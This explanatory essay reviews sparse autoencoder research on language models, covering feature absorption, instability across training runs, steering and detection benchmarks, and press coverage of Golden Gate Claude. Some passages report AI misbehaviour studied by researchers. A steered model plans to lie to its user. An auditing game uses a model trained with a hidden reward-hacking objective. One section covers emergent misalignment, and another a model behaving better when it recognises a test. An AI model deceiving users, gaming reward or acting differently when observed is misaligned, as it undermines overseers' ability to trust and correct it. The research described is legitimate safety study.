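Researchers tested whether the "short" feature in the language model carried the spelling information. They asked the model for the first letter of "short" and set each active feature to zero in turn. The "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the answer. When they first removed the part of its direction that pointed towards "starts with S", setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect.

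Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs identified first letters as well as a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples. First letters are a narrow test, but the cause applies wherever one concept implies another, as in the earlier example of algebra and mathematics. Absorption makes any count of the concepts in a dictionary less reliable, since a feature with the right label may fail to activate on many of the tokens it should cover.

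The measured rates are probably too low, because Chanin and colleagues counted a case only if the general feature was completely off and one specific feature clearly dominated. Their test also did not work in the model's later layers, because it depended on setting features to zero. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of standard tests for SAEs, revised the measure so that it no longer needs this step.

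### Different features from different random seeds

If an SAE uncovers the features a model really has, training it twice should produce much the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on the small model Pythia 160M in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values for training.

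The features of an SAE have no natural order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees or less). By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

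The share of features found in only one SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them still appeared in none of the other eight. Features that several SAEs shared had better-scoring labels on average, but many of the unshared ones were interpretable too. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Each training run therefore misses some interpretable features.

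The overlap was higher for SAEs with ReLU and a sparsity penalty, the type Anthropic used. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs of that type had found more than 90% of features in common. But the overlap fell as dictionaries grew, and Anthropic's were far larger than any that Paulo and Belrose tested. Nobody outside the company can check how many of the 11.7 million live features would reappear in a second run.

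A later study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the missing features matter less than their number implies. It estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. The reconstruction and the model's predictions depended mostly on the stable features. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare details of wording or spelling. Groups of unstable features could also reflect the same underlying structure in different runs, since two SAEs can cover the same small region of activation space but divide it along different directions.

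### No single natural set of features

The choice of dictionary size raises a similar problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find a "canonical" set of features, by which they mean one that is unique, complete and made up of parts that can't be divided further.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether SAEs were complete by inserting features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, one at a time. If the reconstruction improved, the new feature supplied information that the smaller SAE had missed. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the new feature duplicated it. The paper compared eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. The larger SAEs contained both kinds of feature, so the smaller ones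 were incomplete. Templeton and colleagues had noticed the same kind of gap in Claude 3 Sonnet, where the two larger SAEs had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest.

A larger dictionary, however, can replace a smaller one's features with combinations of them, rather than only adding new ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE might have nine, one for each combination, and describe the same square with only one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger set even though it contains no new information.

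Leask and colleagues found evidence of such combinations by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. The second SAE broke a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that training ever larger SAEs is unlikely to produce a canonical set of features, and were unsure whether one exists.

Researchers can measure how much of the variance in a model's activations an SAE explains, or how much worse the model predicts text when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction of those activations. But the percentage of the model's features that an SAE has found is meaningful only if there is a definite list of features to compare it with. The borough test avoids this problem by starting from an existing list of boroughs.

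### Comparisons with random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data, where the true features are known, to test whether a good reconstruction means that an SAE has found the right features. They generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 directions, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were common and others very rare, as concepts are in real text. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 features.

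All four sparse autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the directions they recovered were among the most common, which fits the frequency rule found in Claude 3 Sonnet.

The 71% figure is close to the minimum of 65% that Anthropic reported, so the test is a reason not to read variance explained as the share of features found. It doesn't show that Anthropic's dictionaries recovered less than a tenth of the true features, because the artificial directions were random and a real model's may be arranged so that they are easier or harder to separate. In a version of the test where every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another design, BatchTopK, came close to only three of the 3,200. The result therefore depends heavily on the data and the type of SAE.

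The same researchers compared ordinary SAEs for real models with the restricted ones described earlier, in which part of the SAE stays at or near its random starting values. The difference was small on all four of the usual measures:

| Measure | Ordinary SAEs | Restricted SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (variance explained) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding labelled concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
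| Making targeted changes to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Ordinary SAEs scored higher on three of the four measures, but only by small margins, so a high score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. These small margins and the similar label scores for models with random weights suggest that the tests are part of the problem. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines the tests using 35 SAEs trained on artificial data with known features. For comparison, it adds a perfect SAE built from the true features and some SAEs with random or shuffled weights, which a good test should rate poorly.

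### What newer designs have improved

The clearest progress has been on dead features and shrinkage. The TopK design that Gao and colleagues used on GPT-4 keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each token and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, so it avoids the shrinkage that the penalty causes. It also gave more accurate reconstructions than ReLU SAEs with the same number of active features.

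To prevent dead features, Gao and colleagues started the encoder and decoder with matching directions and added a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. In their largest SAE, 7% of features were dead by the same 10-million-token test that Anthropic used. Without such measures, up to 90% of features could be dead. Their dictionary was half the size of Anthropic's largest but had more live features, about 15 million compared with 11.7 million.

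Improving an SAE on one measure can make it worse on another. TopK SAEs recovered known directions best in the test by Korznikov and colleagues, but Paulo and Belrose found that TopK features were less consistent between seeds than ReLU features. Gao and colleagues also acknowledged that using a fixed number of features per token is probably not ideal, because some tokens need more than others. Matryoshka SAEs, which are hierarchical, recovered slightly more of the moderately common directions in the artificial data but missed some of the most common.

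Absorption is harder to remove because it follows from sparsity itself. Chanin and colleagues found that changing an SAE's size or sparsity was not enough to remove it. In 2026, researchers were still designing new kinds of SAE with this problem in mind. *Tree SAE* is designed to learn hierarchies of features directly, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* uses subspaces instead of single directions. Both measure absorption with first-letter tests.

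### The case for an incomplete dictionary

Several of the researchers who found these problems still think SAEs are worth using. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose describe an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, rather than a complete list of what the model uses. A dictionary that lacks features for some London boroughs can still have a good one for the Golden Gate Bridge. How useful such features are in practice compared with simpler methods is a separate question.

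This is a good defence of claims about features that researchers have found and tested, such as the bridge feature. But some hopes for SAEs depended on finding all of a model's features. Paulo and Belrose cite the idea that a full list of features might let researchers check that a model will never lie. That check would work only if failing to find a feature meant that the model lacked the concept, and the borough test is a direct counterexample.

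## Whether features steer and detect better than simpler methods

An incomplete dictionary is still useful if its features perform some task better than simpler methods do. Researchers have concentrated on steering models and detecting whether a concept is present in a text. Neither task requires dictionary learning, since a developer can steer a model by prompting or fine-tuning it, and can detect a concept by training a linear probe on labelled examples.

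### The claims of 2024

In the small comparison in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, features steered the model in seven cases, and directions built from a few example texts did so in only two of those. Templeton and colleagues adjusted the strength of these directions by hand, lowering it when the model produced nonsense and raising it when nothing changed. Their search was not systematic, but they were convinced they had missed nothing interesting. They also looked at the texts that activated each direction most strongly, as they did for features, and could not interpret any of the directions.

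The researchers argued that a dictionary has to be trained only once, and that finding a feature for a new purpose then usually takes one or a few well-chosen prompts. A probe, by contrast, may need its own dataset for every concept. They wrote that it remained to be seen whether this was a compelling advantage in practice. They had not rigorously tested features against other steering methods, because they aimed to show that features have the effects one would expect from their labels, not to find the best way to steer.

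When Templeton and colleagues set the feature for unsafe code to 5 times its maximum, the model wrote a C program that reserved one byte too few for the text it copied, which is a security flaw. With the feature for secrecy at the same multiple, it planned to lie to the user. Features like these might help someone detect or prevent harmful behaviour, but the researchers stressed that they had not shown any feature to be "actually useful for safety", only that many plausibly were.

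### Steering and social bias

In October 2024 Anthropic tested whether steering could make Claude 3 Sonnet less biased. The researchers chose 29 features related to social bias and political ideology and steered the model with each one at nine strengths between −20 and 20. They then gave it several sets of multiple-choice questions:

- MMLU and PubMedQA, which test general and biomedical knowledge, showed whether steering damaged the model's abilities.
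- BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, covers nine kinds of bias, including those about age, gender and disability.
- Two further sets asked for the model's views on abortion and immigration.

Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 did little damage to the model's accuracy on the knowledge tests, but accuracy fell sharply beyond that range. To the researchers' surprise, the range was the same for all 29 features. If the strengths are in the same units as in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the clamp that made the model identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, at 10 times the feature's maximum activation, was far outside this range.

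Within the safe range, many effects fitted the labels. As the steering strength rose from −5 to 5, a feature for anti-abortion views increased the model's anti-abortion answers by 50%, and a feature for left-wing ideologies reduced them by 47%. Other effects were unexpected. The anti-abortion feature also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. A feature for awareness of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%, although it doesn't necessarily activate on texts about age.

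Steering with a feature for awareness of bias can increase bias. Anthropic suggested that the steered model might overemphasise gender, which the benchmark would count as bias. The feature's label also describes only the topic of the texts that activate it. A feature that activates on discussions of discrimination could make the model's answers more or less discriminatory, and readers can't tell which from its top examples.

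The most encouraging results came from two features, one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives. Turning up either one tended to reduce all nine kinds of bias. At a strength of 5, the multiple perspectives feature lowered the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%, without reducing the model's accuracy on BBQ. The neutrality feature may have reduced accuracy slightly.

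Anthropic did not compare feature steering with steering along directions built from labelled examples. In a small trial on the abortion and immigration questions, it found that prompts affected both the intended topic and other topics about as much as features did. The study covered only 29 features out of millions, and its multiple-choice tests can't measure whether a steered model still writes coherently. Anthropic steered the model on the question as well as the answer, so some effects may have come from a change in how the model processed the question. The researchers concluded that feature steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

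### AxBench

In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues published *AxBench*, a much broader comparison. They tested SAE features against more than a dozen other methods on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter chat versions of Gemma 2. For each of two layers per model, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features. This choice should have favoured SAEs, since every concept came with a feature that supposedly matched it.

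For each concept, the researchers prepared 144 training texts. GPT-4o-mini wrote half of them to include the concept, and the other half were ordinary answers from the model under test. The detection test also included some harder texts that used a related word in a different sense, so a text for the concept of bridges might discuss dental bridges.

For steering, the model answered ten everyday instructions per concept at each of 14 strengths. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 2, judging whether they included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Louapre later scored answers about the Eiffel Tower in the same way. The researchers chose the best strength using half the instructions and tested it on the other half.

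The table gives average scores for the main methods. The detection score works like the scores for automated labels, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
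| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | not tested | 0.914 |

LoRA trains a small set of extra weights, and LoReFT trains a small change to the activations. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction to both detect and steer. Difference-in-means subtracts one average from another, a method Templeton and colleagues tried with a few examples.

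Prompting scored more than five times as high as SAE features at steering. The gap was larger on the bigger model, because prompting rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to 1.07 while SAE features stayed below 0.2. Even prompting scored less than half the maximum, partly because a zero on any of the three ratings gives an answer zero overall.

Difference-in-means also beat SAE features, on about 60% of concepts. Templeton and colleagues had suspected that this simpler method might match SAE features if it had more examples. In this comparison it had 72 texts of each kind instead of one or two. Neither method came close to prompting, so the difference between them matters less to someone who only wants the model to talk about a particular topic.

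At detection, a feature chosen by its label did far worse than a classifier that only counted words. But when Wu and colleagues used the training texts to find the feature that best separated the two groups of texts, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary often contained a good detector that choosing by label missed. The researchers partly blamed Neuronpedia's labels, which often describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. The success of word counts suggests that many test texts were easy to classify from their vocabulary alone.

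### Why a good detector may steer badly

The features that were better at detection were no better at steering. Linear probes showed this even more clearly, with one of the best detection scores and one of the worst steering scores. A direction that detects a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations.

To see how, suppose an activation vector has two coordinates, *c* + *n* and *n*. Here *c* is 1 if the text is about bridges and 0 if it isn't, and *n* depends on something unrelated, such as the length of the text. The best way to detect bridges is to subtract the second coordinate from the first:

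$$(c+n) - n = c$$

This uses the direction (1, −1), which removes the effect of length completely. But a mention of bridges changes the vector only along (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) would also lower the second coordinate, and the later layers might respond as if the length of the text had changed. Difference-in-means gives (1, 0) if the two groups of texts have the same average length.

An SAE feature has an encoder direction, which can be used for detection, and a separate decoder direction, which can be used for steering. Wu and colleagues used each direction for its own task, so the need for different directions can't alone explain why SAE features steered poorly. A feature might also respond to a concept that later layers get from elsewhere, or its effect might be hard to see in the output.

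### Detection with little or poor data

SAEs ought to have an advantage when labelled data is scarce. An activation vector has thousands of coordinates, so with only 20 examples a probe can easily find some combination that separates them by chance. If a few features already correspond to the right concepts, a classifier that uses only those features is less likely to rely on a chance pattern.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. One asked whether a headline had appeared on the front page, for example, and another whether an athlete played basketball. The researchers built their SAE classifiers as follows:

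1. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and took the activation vector for the last token at one layer.
2. They used an SAE to compute the strength of every feature, and kept the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts.
3. They trained a simple classifier, logistic regression, on those strengths.

For comparison, they trained five kinds of classifier directly on the activation vectors, including logistic regression and small neural networks. They then imagined a practitioner who tries every available method and picks the one that does best on validation data, and asked whether adding SAE classifiers to the options would improve this person's results on new data.

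Adding SAE classifiers did not help. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would choose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets and do slightly worse on average as a result. Kantamneni and colleagues then reduced the training data to as few as two examples, and separately made one label much rarer than the other. SAEs gave no meaningful improvement at any setting. They also failed to beat logistic regression when the researchers mislabeled some of the training examples. The main results held on Llama 3.1 8B.

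SAE classifiers were often worse when the new texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with a nearly perfect score of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 on French texts, and it did not activate on the French phrase at all. The Golden Gate Bridge feature had responded to sentences in several languages, so a visitor who knew only that example might expect other features to do the same.

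The features initially seemed better at revealing faults in the data, but ordinary logistic regression could reveal the same faults. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one feature's predictions differed from some of the official labels, and many of those labels turned out to be wrong. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, a feature for punctuation led the researchers to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. On the grammar dataset, the feature still classified the wrongly labelled sentences considerably more accurately than logistic regression did.

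Another early result in favor of SAEs also weakened when the comparison was made fairer. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE classifiers that use each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text. With this method, SAEs did best on 19.6% of a sample of 60 datasets, up from 2.2% with the last token alone. But the simpler methods were still using only the last token, and when they could also use the whole text, the SAEs' share fell to 8.7%. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes a repeated pattern in which promising results for SAEs disappeared whenever the team tried hard to find a strong alternative. It adds that the team had wanted SAEs to win.

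### Detecting harmful intent

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had trained the Gemma Scope SAEs, reported a similar result in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect when a user is asking for something harmful, a task of direct practical interest.

To make the task difficult, the team hid some harmful requests inside jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. It also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as ones that asked only how many words a dangerous request contained. The final test used tricks of both kinds that had not appeared in training, to check whether a detector also worked on unfamiliar ones.

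Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on new kinds of prompt. A classifier using a single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. One using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones. The team suspected that the SAEs had seen too few conversations and trained them further on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap.

Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse on new prompts than probes trained on the original activations, so some of the loss came from information about harmful intent that the reconstruction left out. Smith and colleagues offered two explanations for the rest. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the SAE was working as intended but did not suit the task, or the model may do so and the SAE failed to learn it.

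SAEs did help the team find accidental differences in format between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as a tendency to end in brackets. Removing these differences before the main test slightly favoured the linear probes, which might otherwise have relied on them and done worse on new prompts. But the researchers thought they could plausibly have found the differences without SAEs, given more time.

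After this and similar results elsewhere, the team made basic SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it. Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to be helpful for investigating puzzling behaviour. They also wrote that if you type an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, a feature browser, the active features don't seem to match crisp explanations perfectly.

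### Whether detection was a fair test

In a discussion of the team's post, Marks objected that these experiments do not test the main claims about SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into understandable concepts, a classifier that used only a few of those concepts might still perform no better on new data. Another participant pointed out that a linear probe is almost the ideal tool when someone already has clean examples with and without a concept. An SAE is at a disadvantage because its reconstruction loses some information.

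One of the team's members replied that several failures, not this one alone, had changed his mind. He would have been satisfied if the SAEs had come close to the probes, but such a large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had missed the right concepts or that harmful intent wasn't one.

Marks thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features. He had worked on a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies but relies partly on gender. A person can read the labels of the features the classifier uses and switch off those about gender, without the labelled examples separating gender from profession that a linear probe would need. However, deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepted that the task was easier than he had expected, but maintained that the approach could help where no such simple fix exists.

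### Choosing features by their effects

The poor steering results may come partly from choosing the wrong features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes features that mainly respond to patterns in the input from features that recognisably affect the output. Few features do both well. A browser's labels describe the input a feature responds to, so someone who searches them for "bridges" may find a feature that recognises bridges well but does little to make the model mention them.

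To address this, they use an output score, which estimates how well a feature will steer by measuring its effect on the model's predictions. They report that discarding features with low scores improved steering greatly, enough to compete with methods that learn from labelled examples. Feature pages could show this score next to the label, because visitors can't tell from the activating texts how well a feature will steer.

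In the newest comparison, *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen set out to show that *AxBench* had underestimated SAEs. They replaced automated labels with tags that people had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum. They matched each feature to the tag that best fit the posts where the feature was active on a large share of the tokens. They ignored tags with too few posts, dropped features with low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches.

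They then steered Gemma 2 9B by clamping the chosen features and scored the answers with the AxBench method. On several forums, features did about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but not as well as prompting. To check that their set-up did not simply produce higher scores, they also tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels, and the scores were similar to those Wu and colleagues had reported.

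This is good evidence that some SAE features steer far better than the AxBench average, but two details weaken the comparison with LoRA. Prompting also scored higher with the new tags than with Neuronpedia's labels, possibly because the tags are simpler. LoRA's score came from the original concepts and might also have risen with the new tags. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the best matches, so they tested concepts for which the dictionary was known to have a good feature. A user who wants to steer towards a particular concept can't be sure that the dictionary has a good feature for it.

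Removing the output score from the procedure made only a modest difference. Features that closely matched a human tag usually had the expected effect without it, which surprised the researchers. In *AxBench*, by contrast, choosing features for their ability to detect a concept did not improve steering. This procedure's stricter selection may explain the difference, because Wu and colleagues had to use a feature for every concept, even when the match was poor.

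Jørgensen and Hansen also noticed that the language model judging the answers sometimes gave a zero to ones that were clearly about the right topic, so AxBench scores may be somewhat too low. They still didn't recommend steering with features in products, calling it "an exercise in *controlled* damage" to the model. They thought it was useful in research for testing whether a feature's label is right.

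### Finding concepts nobody was looking for

The tests so far all start from a known concept. Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that this is why SAEs did badly. Anyone who can name a concept can describe it in a prompt or collect examples of it to train a probe. An SAE learns its features without being told what to look for, so it can find concepts that nobody has thought of and so couldn't train a probe for.

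Templeton and colleagues had made the same argument in 2024. They gave the example of an inner conflict feature they had used to make Claude 3 Sonnet answer truthfully that it could not forget a word. They found the feature by looking at which ones were active just before the model's response, and wrote that they might not have predicted it.

They also pointed to research on a model trained to play the board game Othello. Researchers had looked for directions that represent a black or a white piece on each square, but the model instead represents whether a piece belongs to the current player or the opponent. Dictionary learning would have avoided this mistake because, unlike probing, it doesn't require researchers to choose in advance what to look for.

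Anthropic tested discovery more directly in an auditing game (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting known flaws in the systems that score models' answers during training. Teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model, and most identified it, using methods that included SAE features, conversations with the model and searches of its training data.

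The game is stronger evidence than a demonstration because the investigators did not know the answer in advance, but it doesn't show that they needed SAEs. Marks later said that semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by meaning, was a good alternative in the same game. He took this mainly as a sign that training data is easier to understand without interpretability methods than he had realised. But an outside investigator may not have access to that data and would then have to rely on the model itself.

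In June 2025 OpenAI used SAEs to investigate why a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can start to behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* compared features before and after fine-tuning and found several that had become more active, including one for a "toxic persona". When the researchers tested this feature's role by steering, turning it up made the original model behave badly, and turning it down made the fine-tuned model behave better.

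Anthropic has also used features to examine a model before release. For the 2025 system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers looked for features whose activity on tests of bad behaviour increased over training. Some seemed to represent fake or suspicious situations. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model behaved worse in some cases, which suggests that part of its good behaviour depended on recognising a test. The researchers didn't have to collect examples of test recognition in advance, though a probe for it would be possible now that the concept has been identified.

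SAEs have another advantage for this kind of work. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that an SAE can offer many separate features to examine, whereas a simple classifier finds a single direction that best separates two groups of texts. It is harder to measure whether this leads to discoveries that other methods would miss than to measure accuracy, and in several of these cases a simpler method later found the same thing.

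### Which method suits which task

The evidence suggests that prompting is the best way to make a model talk about a chosen topic, and that fine-tuning is second best. Steering with carefully selected features can work nearly as well as some kinds of fine-tuning but has not matched prompting. For detecting a known concept with labelled examples, linear probes and difference-in-means take less compute than SAE features and are usually at least as accurate. The case for SAEs is strongest when nobody knows what to look for, or when someone wants to inspect and remove parts of a classifier without labelled examples. In those cases, SAE results are hypotheses that other tests can check.

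Golden Gate Claude could not show whether features steer better than simpler methods, because it had no baseline. Visitors saw one model with one feature turned up, and could not compare it with Claude 3 Sonnet prompted to mention the bridge, or with the same model steered along a direction built from a hundred texts about San Francisco. The following year, Louapre compared feature steering with prompting for the Eiffel Tower, and prompting worked much better.

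## How Anthropic and the press described the work

The public heard about the work within days, while researchers needed months to compare features with simpler methods. In May 2024, people could read about it in the paper, Anthropic's posts for general readers, news articles or headlines. These all covered the same experiments, but differed mainly in how strong their claims were and how early they mentioned the limitations.

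### The paper and Anthropic's posts

Templeton and colleagues gave their paper the subtitle *Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet*. In the first paragraph they write that they are "pleased to report extracting high-quality features". In the third they warn against reading too much into the existence of features for things like deception, and call the research very preliminary. These opening paragraphs make clear that the features might not matter for safety, but they don't include the fact that the dictionaries were incomplete.

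Anthropic published *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, a post for general readers, the same day as the paper. Its title refers to mapping a mind, whereas the paper's title refers to extracting features. Anthropic announced "a significant advance in understanding the inner workings of AI models" and twice called the work "the first ever detailed look inside a modern, production-grade large language model". It compared scaling up from its one-layer model to going from a backyard bottle rocket to a Saturn V.

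The post is more careful in other places. Anthropic called its map "rough" and explained that a feature for sycophantic praise means only that Claude could be sycophantic. The main limits are in one paragraph near the end. The features found are a small subset of the concepts the model has learned. Researchers still had to find the circuits, or chains of steps, in which the model uses them, and to show that safety-related features could make a model safer.

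One passage in the post goes further than the evidence. Anthropic reasoned that because changing features changes the model's behaviour, the features are "likely to be a faithful part" of the model's internal picture of the world. But the researchers reported steering results for only about fifteen of the millions of features the post covers, mostly at strengths that never occur naturally. Anthropic also suggested, without offering a test, that the arrangement of features might explain Claude's ability to make analogies, since the feature for inner conflict is close to ones for relationship breakups and the phrase "catch-22".

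Two days later, Anthropic introduced Golden Gate Claude as the product of research in which it "began to map out the inner workings" of the model. The company hedged with the word "began" and labelled the model a research demonstration. But it didn't mention in the announcement that the set of features was incomplete, which visitors could learn only from the longer post or the paper. It also described fine-tuning as a way to create "a new black box", which implies that clamping leaves a model that is easier to inspect. The researchers did know exactly which quantity they had changed, but they could not trace how the later layers turned it into a love story about a car and a bridge.

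Anthropic made its most ambitious promise to businesses in *Unlocking AI understanding*, an undated information sheet. Its section on the future says the company's techniques "promise an audit trail" showing how a model arrived at a particular answer. An audit trail would have to record the steps from question to answer, but the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet describe a single layer halfway through the model. The sheet also says that the research is at an early stage.

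### The news articles

Kevin Roose covered the work for the New York Times on 21 May. Other newspapers republished his article, including the Deccan Herald and Malaysia's The Star, which used the headline *AI's black boxes just got a little less mysterious*. Billy Perrigo wrote about it for TIME. GZERO Media's *Looking inside the black box* and Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) were shorter pieces. On 31 May, the Times podcast Hard Fork interviewed an Anthropic researcher about Golden Gate Claude in *Google Eats Rocks + A Win for A.I. Interpretability + Safety Vibe Check* (2024). The table uses the episode's published description.

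| Outlet, date and headline | What it presents as known | Limits, and whose they are | Researchers outside Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roose, New York Times, 21 May: "AI's black boxes just got a little less mysterious" | Anthropic found roughly 10 million features and can change the model's behaviour with them | Chris Olah of Anthropic: far from solved, with billions of features likely in the largest models | Jacob Andreas of MIT |
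| TIME, May 2024 | A "breakthrough" that lets researchers scan a model's "brain" and alter its behaviour | Anthropic's researchers: most features not found, and use for safety needs more study | None |
| GZERO Media: "Looking inside the black box" | Anthropic found 10 million features and can turn them on or off | None | Andreas, quoted from the Times |
| Axios, 24 May: "Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain" | Researchers mapped "portions" of the model's "mind" and can adjust it directly | The paper: no estimate of how many features exist | None |
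| Hard Fork, 31 May, episode description | The bridge experiment is "a major breakthrough" in understanding language models | None | None |

Nearly all the limitations mentioned in these pieces come from Anthropic. Roose covered them at the greatest length. He reported Olah's warning that interpretability was still far from solved, and that finding every feature would cost too much for all but the richest AI companies. He added that even a full list of features would not be enough to explain a large model. Roose also described Anthropic's team as "among the first" to study a full-size model in this way, which is more cautious than the "first ever" in the company's post.

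Andreas, the only outside researcher in the table, had read a summary of the research. According to Roose, he saw it as a hopeful sign that large-scale interpretability might be possible. GZERO Media then used his words to support the hope that AI companies would "soon have much more control over their creations", but Andreas had described what understanding models would allow without saying when that would happen. None of the articles contains an independent assessment of the full results.

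Roose, Perrigo and GZERO Media all attribute a "breakthrough" to Anthropic. The word isn't in either of the company's May posts, where the closest equivalents are "significant advance" and "important milestone". Employees may well have used it in interviews. Olah told TIME that interpretability had long been on its own island, far from any connection to AI safety, and that he thought this was no longer true. The Hard Fork description goes further than the articles and presents the bridge experiment itself, which tested one feature, as the breakthrough.

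Small changes in wording can also change a claim. Roose wrote that one feature was active "whenever" someone asked Claude to talk about San Francisco. This is a claim about sensitivity (the feature is active whenever the topic comes up), but the paper mostly tested specificity (the topic is present whenever the feature is active). Anthropic's announcement of Golden Gate Claude has a similar problem. It described a combination of neurons that activates when the model encounters a mention of the bridge, and in ordinary English "activates when" can mean either. A journalist would have had no reason to suspect the difference mattered.

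The headlines vary more than the articles. "A little less mysterious" is a modest claim. Steven Levy's Wired article, which DarwinGov's *AI Is Not a Black Box and It's Not Artificial* credits as a source, was headlined "AI Is a Black Box. Anthropic Figured Out a Way to Look Inside." This is bolder, but the paper did provide roughly that. Axios referred to a whole brain in its headline but only to "portions" of a mind in its first sentence. The least accurate headline is VentureBeat's *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge*. Anthropic changed a number inside the model and told it nothing false, and the replies don't show what the model thought. The article itself reports that the research was very early and limited in scope.

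Some outlets also mistook the post for the paper. VentureBeat attributed the sentence about the "first ever detailed look" to the researchers' paper, although it comes from the post. In June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) directed readers to "a paper" called "Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model". Frazier, Batson and Patja (2025) listed the post as one of two research papers in their introduction to a podcast episode on the legal site Lawfare. Readers who followed these references would have found the post's broader claims and its one paragraph on limits, and might not have known that a longer and more cautious document existed.

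### The map

A map should cover its territory, place things accurately and show the connections between them. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet cover one layer, and the researchers found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs. This incompleteness is easy to overlook because a map of features shows only what the SAE found, so a missing borough doesn't leave a blank area the way an unexplored region does on a printed map.

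The accuracy of a feature map is also harder to check than that of an ordinary map. A surveyor can go back to a street to check its name, but nobody has an independent list of the concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, and most features have only an automated label. There is some support for the features' positions. Anthropic found features for the Golden State Warriors, California's governor Gavin Newsom and Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo* close to the one for the bridge, and reasonably concluded that the model's organisation of concepts matches human ideas of similarity "at least somewhat".

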